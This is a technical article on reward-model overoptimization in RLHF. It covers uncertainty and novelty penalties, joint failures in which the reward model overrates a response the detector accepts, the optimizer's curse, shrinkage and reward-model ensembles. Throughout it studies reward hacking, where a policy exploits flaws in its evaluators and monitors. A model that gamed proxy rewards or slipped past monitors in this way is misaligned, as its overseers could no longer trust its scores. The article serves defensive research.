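# Uncertainty penalties and out-of-distribution detectors under optimization pressure in reward learning

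## How a policy is trained against a reward model with a penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model to produce responses people prefer. Raters compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Training starts from a base model, usually one that developers have already tuned on written demonstrations.

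Reward models score some responses too highly, and an algorithm that searches for high scores finds those responses. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty when the score seems uncertain or the response looks unfamiliar. But the algorithm then searches for high penalized scores, so it also finds responses that the penalty fails to correct for.

### Fitting the reward model to comparisons

Raters seldom write down scores. They see a prompt $x$ and two responses, and pick one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, connects those choices to a score $r(x,y)$. It gives the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as

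$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 to about 95%. Fitting adjusts the model's parameters to maximize the average log-probability of the raters' choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the usual construction. Developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number, then train the whole network on the comparisons. If they train only the new layer, the task is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' feature vectors.

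The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes nothing. This matters when measuring uncertainty by comparing several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that two reward models can have different constants for the same prompt, so their scores differ even though their preferences agree. They add a term to the fitting objective that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate reward-model uncertainty, uses the same correction because differences between the constants would otherwise be counted as uncertainty.

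### Two ways of optimizing against it

Best-of-$n$ needs no further training. For each prompt, the policy generates $n$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger $n$ puts more optimization pressure on the reward model.

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far such a procedure moves from the base model. It is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new probability and its probability under the base model, measured in nats. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which Eisenstein and colleagues treat as an upper bound. The formula gives 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 5.9 for a thousand, and only 10 for sixty thousand.

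Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_0$ for the base model. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and makes many small updates. In the implementation that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the KL charge accrues token by token as $\beta$ times the difference in log-probability between policy and base model.

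The optimal policy for this objective, which no training run reaches, multiplies each response's base probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then normalizes. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and one response scores a point higher than another, the odds shift in its favor by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so a response that the base model almost never writes can become the usual one.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimization

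The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The quality that developers want is the gold reward, which nobody can observe directly at scale, so experiments need a stand-in. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 synthetic comparisons, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Other experiments use a check of whether the final answer is correct as the stand-in.

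Overoptimization means that further optimization raises the proxy reward while the gold reward levels off or falls. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) give a clear example in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They sampled responses to grade-school math problems from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and, for each problem, kept the one that an open reward model scored highest. As the number of responses per problem grew, accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 responses. On a harder and more varied set of reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

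Replacing the human raters with AI judges or automatic checkers does not remove the problem. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that these are proxies too, since a checker that reads only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. They argue that strong optimization moves the policy into regions where the evaluator had little training data and the score depends mostly on superficial correlates of quality.

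Eisenstein and colleagues show how little preference data constrains reward models in such regions. They trained 25 reward models on the same summarization preferences, varying only the random seeds. At each model size, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out comparisons was less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of the same sixteen summaries, their choices differed more than half the time.

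### Lack of data and disagreement among raters

A reward model's prediction for a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of similar training data, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the labels, such as when raters disagree. More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

Label noise and disagreement between reward models can't be told apart from the average predicted probability alone. If two reward models both give a response a 50% chance of winning, the variance of the predicted label is 0.25, all of it from label noise. If they instead give it 10% and 90%, the average is still 50% and the total variance is still 0.25, but 0.16 comes from the disagreement between the models and only 0.09 from label noise. A penalty meant to target reward-model error should depend on the 0.16.

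Human raters often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between raters at 60 to 75%. A reward model that correctly predicts an even split has made no error, as *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) states explicitly. Some methods nevertheless penalize disagreement between raters as well as disagreement between models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, measures the two separately and lowers the reward for either. Penalizing rater disagreement can be reasonable for someone who wants to avoid contested responses, but it is a choice about values and does little to catch a reward model that is wrong.

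### The penalized objective

Liu and colleagues write the general form as the learned reward minus a weighted score:

$$r_{\text{pen}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y).$$

Here $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $s$ is the nonnegative penalty, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Best-of-n selects the response with the highest $r_{\text{pen}}$. In reinforcement learning, $r_{\text{pen}}$ replaces $r$ inside the expectation, and the KL term is unchanged.

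An uncertainty penalty computes $s$ from an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Coste and colleagues, for example, train several reward models and subtract a multiple of the variance of their scores. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive a value for that multiple. They model an adversary that can worsen the reward distribution but is penalized for doing so, and they set the weight of the adversary's penalty equal to the KL coefficient $\beta$, which they say is for simplicity. If the uncertainty is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the penalized reward is $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 implies a weight of 5 on the variance. They add that the formula helps only if the variance tracks the reward model's actual uncertainty.

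A novelty penalty computes $s$ by comparing the response with some reference data, without assessing the reward. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and use its prediction error as $s$. This error needs to be small on typical responses and large on atypical ones. Any out-of-distribution detector, a function that scores or flags inputs unlike a model's training data, can be used in the same way.

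Uncertainty and novelty penalties can differ for the same response. Several reward models may give similar scores to a response in a bizarre format, so its uncertainty is low even though its novelty is high. They may also give very different scores to an ordinary paragraph. Below, "detector" means whatever produces $s$.

There is a condition under which all this works. Let $u$ be the gold reward, and suppose the reward model's error never exceeds the penalty, so that $|\hat r - u| \le \lambda s$ for every response. The penalized reward is then never higher than the gold reward. If $\hat y$ is the response with the highest penalized reward and $y$ is any rival,

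$$u(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(\hat y) - \lambda s(\hat y) \;\ge\; \hat r(y) - \lambda s(y) \;\ge\; u(y) - 2\lambda s(y).$$

If the penalty on each response is at least as large as the reward model's error, the response with the highest penalized reward can be worse than another response by at most twice that other response's penalty. So if a good response has a small penalty, the chosen response must be nearly as good. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting* explicitly makes a similar assumption, that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be.

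### Joint failures

A joint failure, which is a response that the reward model overrates and the detector accepts as familiar or certain, breaks the bound. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example in which all the reward models gave positive scores to a long-winded reply that failed to address the request, so their disagreement didn't signal the error. They also show a case where the penalty idea works. Only one reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, so disagreement between the models could expose the error.

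Four invented responses to one prompt show what follows, with $\lambda = 1$:

| Response | Gold reward | Reward error | Proxy reward | Penalty | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and familiar | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Good and novel | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Bad and flagged | −1.0 | +5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Bad and unflagged | −1.0 | +4.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

Without a penalty, the bad and flagged response wins with a score of 4.0. The penalty lowers that score to 1.0, but the bad and unflagged response then wins, as it would for any reward error above 3. If the table ended at the bad and flagged response, the good and familiar one would win.

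Increasing $\lambda$ does not help, because the good and familiar response and the bad and unflagged response both have a penalty of 0.2, so the gap between them stays at one point. A larger $\lambda$ only lowers the score of the good and novel response, which has the highest gold reward of the four. The novel response would rank above the familiar one if $\lambda$ were below about 0.28, but then the flagged response would rank first again.

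The rarity of the joint failure gives limited protection under optimization. Suppose the base model writes responses like the good and familiar one half the time, and responses like the bad and unflagged one once in 10,000. A developer who tests the detector on 10,000 ordinary samples would expect to find one such miss, which lowers measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. With the same detector and test result, the failure rate depends on how strongly the policy is optimized. With best-of-16, a joint failure is among the candidates for 0.16% of prompts, and it wins whenever it appears. The figure rises to about 10% with 1,000 draws and 63% with 10,000. Under the ideal policy for $\beta = 0.1$, the one-point gap turns odds of 1 to 5,000 into more than 4 to 1 in favor of the bad response. At $\beta = 0.2$, the odds would be about 1 to 34.

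A detector used as a penalty needs to be accurate at the maximum of the penalized score, and high average accuracy on ordinary samples may not ensure this. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) provides some direct evidence. Real monitors used as training penalties did worse than simulated monitors with lower accuracy but uncorrelated errors. Most comparisons of detectors do not measure accuracy at the maximum. *RewardUQ*, for example, evaluates its uncertainty estimates on fixed test sets and deliberately leaves out reinforcement learning to study the estimates in isolation.

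The first step in building such a system is to choose the penalty, because it determines which errors can go unflagged. The next step is a test that searches for joint failures, since random samples will mostly miss them. The results help set the limit on optimization, which can be a cap on $n$, a number of training steps or a KL budget. The policy's responses drift away from anything in the test, so someone has to keep checking during the run that the penalty still separates good responses from bad ones.

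## How selection inflates an estimated reward, and how far shrinkage corrects it

Best-of-n tends to pick overrated responses even when the reward model's errors average zero. The top-scoring response usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it has a large positive error. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described and named this effect in decision analysis. When a manager estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option is on average worth less than its estimate.

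### Why the winner disappoints

Their illustration has three options, each worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the manager who chooses that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The gap grows with the number of options. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives it as 0.56 for two options and 1.74 for fifteen.

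Real differences between the options narrow the gap, though less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, found an error in their simulation. With true values one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time.

The general argument is short. Let $u_j$ be the gold reward of candidate $j$ and $\hat r_j$ its estimate. Let $J$ be the candidate with the highest estimate and $j^*$ the one that is really best. If the gold rewards are fixed and the estimates are unbiased,

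$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r_J] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat r_{j^*}] \;=\; u_{j^*} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u_J].$$

The first step holds because $\hat r_J$ is the highest estimate, and the last because no candidate beats the best one. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö prove that the gap is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong candidate.

Suppose 100 responses have gold rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, and each estimate adds an independent standard normal error. The estimates then have a variance of 2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages $2.51 \times \sqrt 2 = 3.55$. Gold reward and error have the same variance, so on average each makes up half of the highest estimate. The response with that estimate therefore has an average gold reward of 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

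The best of the 100 responses has an average gold reward of 2.51, so choosing by estimate also loses 0.73 in gold reward. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls this loss regret, separates it from the overstatement of the winner's value, and shows that a correction can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Shrinking estimates toward a prior mean

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". Before looking at the score, suppose that a response's gold reward is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. This is the prior. Given the gold reward $u$, suppose that the estimate $\hat r$ is normal with mean $u$ and variance $\eta^2$. This is the likelihood. Multiplying the two densities gives the posterior, whose logarithm is, up to a constant,

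$$-\frac{(u-m)^2}{2\tau^2} - \frac{(\hat r-u)^2}{2\eta^2}.$$

This is quadratic in $u$, so the posterior is also normal and its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu = m + w(\hat r - m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\eta^2},$$

and the posterior variance is $\sigma^2 = w\eta^2$. Statisticians call the move from $\hat r$ to $\mu$ shrinkage. The noisier the estimate, the smaller $w$ is and the closer $\mu$ lies to the prior mean. With 100 candidates and equal variances, $w$ is one half, and the winner's 3.55 shrinks to 1.77, as it should.

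Shrinking estimates to their posterior means corrects for selection because the choice of response depends only on the estimates, not on the gold rewards. Given the estimates, the choice is fixed, and the posterior mean of the chosen response is its expected gold reward. The difference between that posterior mean and the actual gold reward therefore averages zero for any set of estimates. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö state this for arbitrary distributions, provided that the posterior is correct. Ranking by posterior mean also gives the highest expected gold reward of any selection based on the same estimates.

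*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for product experiments at Meta, with one exception. If a team tests one change many times and keeps only the results that pass a threshold, the posterior needs an explicit correction for the discarded results. The equivalent for reward models would be scoring one response with models trained from several seeds and reporting only the highest score.

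If every candidate has the same prior and error variance, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so the same response is selected and the regret is still 0.73. Only the reported reward becomes more accurate. In reinforcement learning, halving every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling $\beta$, so uniform shrinkage amounts to a tighter KL limit.

Shrinkage can change the ranking when some estimates are noisier than others. For example, with a prior of mean 0 and variance 1, a familiar response with an estimate of 1.5 and an error standard deviation of 0.5 has $w = 0.8$ and a posterior mean of 1.2. A novel response with an estimate of 4 and an error standard deviation of 2 has $w = 0.2$ and a posterior mean of 0.8, so it ranks below the familiar one. But if the detector puts the novel response's error standard deviation at 0.5, its calculated posterior mean becomes 3.2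 and it ranks first, although its expected gold reward is still 0.8.

### From shrinkage to a variance penalty

Many uncertainty penalties take the form $\hat r - k\eta$, the estimate minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Shrinkage subtracts

$$\hat r - \mu = \frac{\eta^2}{\tau^2+\eta^2}\,(\hat r - m),$$

which depends on the score as well as the noise. In the example it takes 0.6 standard deviations off the familiar response and 1.6 off the novel one, so no single $k$ reproduces it. A $k$ above 1.67 would at least give the same ranking. The two rules move in opposite directions for a noisy response that scores below the prior mean, since shrinkage raises its score and the penalty lowers it further.

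A developer who already ranks by a correct posterior mean gains no expected gold reward by subtracting more. A further penalty makes sense for someone who dislikes risk or doubts the posterior. The adversary that Hahami and colleagues use to derive their variance penalty gives that doubt a precise form. If $p$ is the distribution over one response's reward and $Q$ is the adversary's replacement for it, the effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

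$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) \Big\}.$$

Define $Q^*$ as $p$ reweighted by $e^{-r/\beta}$ and normalized, which moves probability toward low rewards. Substituting this definition turns the expression in braces into

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

Only the first term depends on $Q$, and it is zero when $Q = Q^*$. The effective reward is therefore $-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. For a normal $p$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $\exp(-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, which gives the penalized reward quoted earlier:

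$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

In this case the adversary lowers the mean by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and pays half of that back in KL cost.

The same paper derives the opposite sign for the uncertainty term from a different starting point. It treats "this response is optimal" as an event with probability $e^{r/\beta}$, after shifting the rewards so that the highest is zero, and averages that probability over the uncertain reward. The effective reward is then $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which equals $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$ for a normal distribution. Uncertainty raises the effective reward because the exponential gives more weight to a possible high reward than to an equally distant low one.

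Adding a bonus for uncertainty makes sense when someone will check the result, such as when choosing responses to send to raters, because a mistaken high score then uses only one label. Hahami and colleagues instead subtract a penalty to counter reward hacking, where the policy would exploit the mistake. The standard RLHF objective is linear in the reward, so averaging it over a trusted distribution over rewards leaves only the mean, $\mu$. Maximizing expected gold reward therefore justifies neither the bonus nor the penalty.

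With $\beta = 0.5$, the three cases from the example come out as follows:

| Response | Estimate | Reported error s.d. | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Novel | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Novel, error understated | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The optimistic rule picks the novel response and the pessimistic rule rejects it. Pessimism has almost no effect in the last row because the understated error makes the posterior variance small as well.

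The formula for general $p$ also connects the rules that Coste and colleagues proposed for combining several reward models. As $\beta$ grows, the effective reward approaches the average score, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average is exact only for a normal distribution. Suppose that eight of ten reward models score a response at 3 and the other two at −1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives −0.84, while the variance penalty gives −10.6, far below any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the shape of a distribution.

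They derive these rules but do not test them in a training run. They also suggest that a hand-tuned weight on the variance may work in practice because it compensates for errors in the variance estimate, which a weight fixed at $1/(2\beta)$ cannot do.

### When the error variance is wrong

The error in the example's last row was large, but a smaller one is enough to reverse the ranking. The novel response's true standard deviation is 2, and it overtakes the familiar response once the reported value falls below 1.53, which understates the variance by about 42%. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five scores has a typical relative error of 71%. If the five scores are independent normal draws with the right spread, the estimate falls low enough to reverse this ranking about one time in three.

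Optimization also selects for these mistakes. Among novel responses with high scores, those whose errors are understated have their scores shrunk least, so they rank highest. The curse then applies to the variance estimates as well as the reward estimates, and the accuracy of the variance estimates on the selected responses matters more than their average accuracy on ordinary ones.

Correcting a reward model's average bias without accounting for noise can make selection worse. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with two groups of ten options. In one group, the true values vary widely and the estimates are precise but 2 points too high. In the other, the true values vary little, and the estimates have almost no bias but an error standard deviation of 10. The best option is probably in the precise group, but the highest estimate probably comes from the noisy one. Correcting each group's bias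 lowers the precise estimates by 2 and the noisy ones by only 0.1, so the chosen option comes from the noisy group even more often, and its average true value falls by about 0.40.

### Errors that candidates share

The normal-normal formula treats each candidate's error as independent. An error that raises every candidate's score for a prompt by the same amount can't affect which one is selected. The harm comes from an error that only some candidates share, such as a reward model's bias toward longer responses.

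Suppose 50 of the 100 candidates are long, and the reward model overrates every long response by 2 points on top of the independent error. A long response now wins nearly every time, with an average estimate of about 5.2. Shrinking that estimate by half gives 2.6, but the winner's gold reward averages about 1.6, an overstatement of one point that recurs on every prompt.

A Bayesian could include the shared error in the likelihood, with a distribution for its size. Expected disappointment would then be zero, but only on average over many reward models, some of which favor length and some of which penalize it. A developer has one reward model, so optimizing over more prompts repeats the same error instead of averaging it out.

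A second reward model trained on separate comparisons removes independent noise from the winner's estimate. If it also overrates length by 2, it will score these winners at about 3.6. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies this problem in models that assign people to treatments or places. In its simulated refugee-matching task, no assignment could raise employment above the level of random assignment. The usual method, which uses the same predictive model to choose assignments and estimate their benefit, still reported gains of around 60%.

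They also construct examples in which the false gain can be arbitrarily large even though the model is well calibrated and accurate on held-out data, and separate data are used for choosing and for evaluating. In one example, the error comes from ridge regression, which pulls a model's coefficients toward zero, as a normal prior centered on zero does. So shrinkage can itself produce errors for an optimizer to exploit when the prior doesn't fit.

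### Heavy tails

When the gold rewards and the errors are both normally distributed, shrinkage removes the same fraction of every estimate's distance from the prior mean. If one of them has a heavier tail, meaning that extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, that fraction is too large or too small for extreme estimates, depending on which one has the heavy tail.

Mudd and colleagues simulated heavy-tailed true effects with normal errors. In this setting, an extreme estimate often reflects a large true effect, so uniform shrinkage reduces it too much. In the most heavy-tailed simulations, uniform shrinkage did worse than no correction. Their method adapts the prior variance to each experiment, so the amount it subtracts tends to zero as the estimate grows.

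When errors are occasionally very large, extreme estimates need the most shrinkage. Suppose gold rewards are standard normal, and the error in the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 for 99% of responses and 10 for the other 1%, with nothing to mark which responses belong to the 1%. A response with an estimate of 2 then has a posterior mean reward of 1.59, while one with an estimate of 6 has a posterior mean of only 0.06, because an estimate that high almost certainly comes from the 1%. A normal formula with the correct overall error variance, 1.25, would shrink these estimates to 0.9 and 2.7 and choose the wrong response. The adaptive method from Meta would do even worse here, because it shrinks extreme estimates least.

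Overoptimization resembles the second case more than the first, so a reward model's highest scores may be its least reliable. Multiplying every score by the same fraction can't account for this difference in reliability. For heavy-tailed reward distributions, Hahami and colleagues suggest replacing the exponential average with one based on quantiles, such as the mean of the worst few percent of possible rewards.

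### Where the prior comes from

Anyone applying shrinkage has to supply $m$, $\tau^2$ and $\eta^2$. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post that recommends the Bayesian remedy, objects that the adjusted estimates still depend on prior estimates and on knowing how uncertain they are, so at worst the adjustment "masks old mistakes". Recent studies partly support the objection, though they don't show that shrinkage with rough values is useless.

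In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, uniform shrinkage with the correct prior removed the selection bias at every threshold. As the true average effect moved away from the assumed value of zero, the shrunken estimate got steadily worse and the uncorrected estimate got better. They then checked 167 real experiments against repeats of the same experiments. Uniform shrinkage reduced the average absolute error by 12% compared with the uncorrected estimates, and their adaptive version reduced it by 21%. No one was searching for product changes that the estimator would misjudge, so shrinkage would probably help less with a reward model under optimization.

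They also simulated hidden selection, in which an experiment had to pass on two measures but the analysis used only one. Uniform shrinkage performed worse as the true effects on the two measures became more correlated. Something similar can happen in policy training. The ideal KL-regularized policy reweights responses by their scores alone, so among responses with the same score, the mix of good and overrated ones is the same as in the base model. Real training also shifts the policy toward particular styles, which can change that mix and make a prior fitted to the base model's responses wrong.

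Berman and colleagues compared several non-Bayesian corrections and found that none was best in every case. When the options were equally good, the best method was to choose the winner on one part of the data and estimate its value on another. When the differences were large, the uncorrected estimate had the least bias. It also limited regret best, or made no difference to it. So even without an explicit prior, choosing a correction requires some idea of how much the options really differ.

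Developers can estimate the prior from responses with gold labels, but some of those responses must be ones that were not selected. In a simulation by Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, the true values had a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Fitting only the selected options gave a mean of 4.01 and a standard deviation of 0.61. Their algorithm, which also uses the estimates of the rejected options, gave 3.00 and 0.99.

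A prior mean that is too high favors the responses with the noisiest scores, because they shrink furthest toward it. In the earlier example, raising the prior mean from 0 to 1 with the variances unchanged gives estimated rewards of 1.4 for the familiar response and 1.6 for the novel one, so the novel response ranks higher even though its error is reported correctly. A developer who gold-labels only the top response from each best-of-n draw risks setting the prior mean too high, and can avoid this by also labeling a random sample of the responses that were not selected.

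## Building a penalty from the reward model's uncertainty

Shrinkage needs an error variance for each response, but a standard reward model outputs only a score. Developers can estimate the variance in several ways, each of which misses different errors. They can train several reward models and compare their scores. With less compute, they can use one model and either measure how well its training data cover a response's features or train it to predict a spread of scores.

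### Ensembles of separate reward models

The most direct method trains $k$ reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Training costs $k$ times as much, and all $k$ models must score every response during policy training. Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$:

$$\bar r = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

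Suppose three models score response A at 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and response B at 4.0, 3.8 and 0.6.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.80 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | 0.60 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.00 | 1.59 | A |

The minimum is never too high if at least one model scores the response correctly or too low. But neither conservative rule identifies which model is right. If 4.0 and 3.8 are accurate, B is the better response, and both rules reject it because one model scores it too low.

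B's variance is 2.43 and A's is 0.007, so the variance penalty changes the choice from B to A when $\lambda$ reaches 0.33. If a developer doubles every score, the variances quadruple and the threshold falls to 0.17. With a penalty on the standard deviation, the threshold would stay the same because the standard deviation doubles along with the scores.

Constant offsets can do more damage. If the third model adds 3 to every score for this prompt, it still ranks A and B the same way. But A's scores become 2.0, 2.1 and 4.9, while B's become 4.0, 3.8 and 3.6. A now looks uncertain and B looks certain, so both conservative rules pick B. An ensemble therefore needs the centering term described earlier, or another way to remove the offsets.

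Coste and colleagues tested the rules on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to provide the gold reward. Their main ensemble had five proxy models of 44 million parameters each. They shared a pretrained backbone and training data, and differed only in the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

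They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, while the mean overoptimized when labels were noisy. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than the single-model average, and with noisy labels it was up to about 75% higher. These percentages are hard to interpret because the gold score has no natural zero. Win rates avoid that problem and show a smaller gain. With noisy labels, the response chosen using the variance penalty beat the one chosen by a single model 58.2% of the time, and the response chosen using the plain mean did so 57.8% of the time, so by this measure nearly all the benefit came from averaging.

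Under PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly reduced gold reward. Going from three models to four helped noticeably, but a fifth made little difference.

The variance penalty does not discourage false details that all five reward models accept, as the sample outputs illustrate. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a PPO policy trained on a single reward model repeated the same few sentences about hubs. The policy trained with the penalty wrote a more varied answer but placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, though it is much closer and to the south.

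### Adapters and output heads on a shared backbone

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed to store an ensemble. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $UV$, where $U$ has only $r$ columns and $V$ only $r$ rows. The developer stores one backbone and a small adapter for each ensemble member. Each adapter still needs its own pass through the network to score a response, so the method saves more memory than computation.

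Adapters that start from the same backbone tend to agree too much. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, add a term to the training objective that rewards differences between them. They stack the $V$ matrices of $N$ adapters into one matrix $S$ with $Nr$ rows and compute

$$\frac{\lVert S\rVert_*}{\lVert S\rVert_F},$$

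where the numerator is the sum of the singular values of $S$ and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the adapters are copies of one another, the ratio is at most $\sqrt r$. If all the rows are orthogonal and equally long, it is $\sqrt{Nr}$, which is 2.2 times larger for five adapters. The term measures differences between weights, though, and adapters with different weights can still make the same mistake.

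They then penalize the standard deviation of the adapters' scores. In their summarization experiment, a policy trained on the diverse ensemble's average score still overoptimized significantly. Adding the penalty eliminated this overoptimization, with a lower final proxy reward and a higher final gold reward than without it. A working penalty should lower the proxy reward, because it steers the policy away from outputs with high but uncertain scores. But an excessive penalty also lowers the proxy reward, so developers need the gold reward to tell the two cases apart.

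The evidence for the diversity term is mixed. It raised accuracy on held-out comparisons from 71.0% to 72.0% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but had no effect for a much smaller one. The optimization runs are more relevant. In those runs, the ordinary adapters' uncertainty rose quickly over the first 50 nats of KL divergence, which made it hard to distinguish good responses from overoptimized ones. With the diversity term, the uncertainty rose more gradually.

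Zhai and colleagues also explain why a KL penalty may not be enough. If the policy writes a bad response less often than the base model does, the KL penalty for that response is negative and raises the reward. An uncertainty penalty can still lower the reward in that case.

Output heads take less compute than adapters because one pass through a frozen backbone serves the whole ensemble. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units. A training term keeps each head near its own random starting weights so that the heads stay different. But all the heads receive the same features. If the backbone represents a bad response and a good one identically, each head gives both responses the same score, so the heads' disagreement is also the same for both.

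### Uncertainty from the last layer

A reward model's output layer usually computes $\phi^\top e$, where $e$ is the last-layer embedding of the prompt and response and $\phi$ is a vector of weights. A formula from linear regression then estimates the uncertainty without extra models. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use

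$$u = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = cI + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum covers every response in the preference data, $c$ is a small constant and $b$ sets the size of the confidence region. The value is large when $e$ points in a direction that few training responses covered. Developers can compute $M^{-1}$ once, and each new response then takes about $d^2$ multiplications for an embedding of dimension $d$. With 4,096 dimensions that is 17 million, far fewer than a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network and leaves an unknown constant in the error bound, so $u$ is only an approximate limit on the error.

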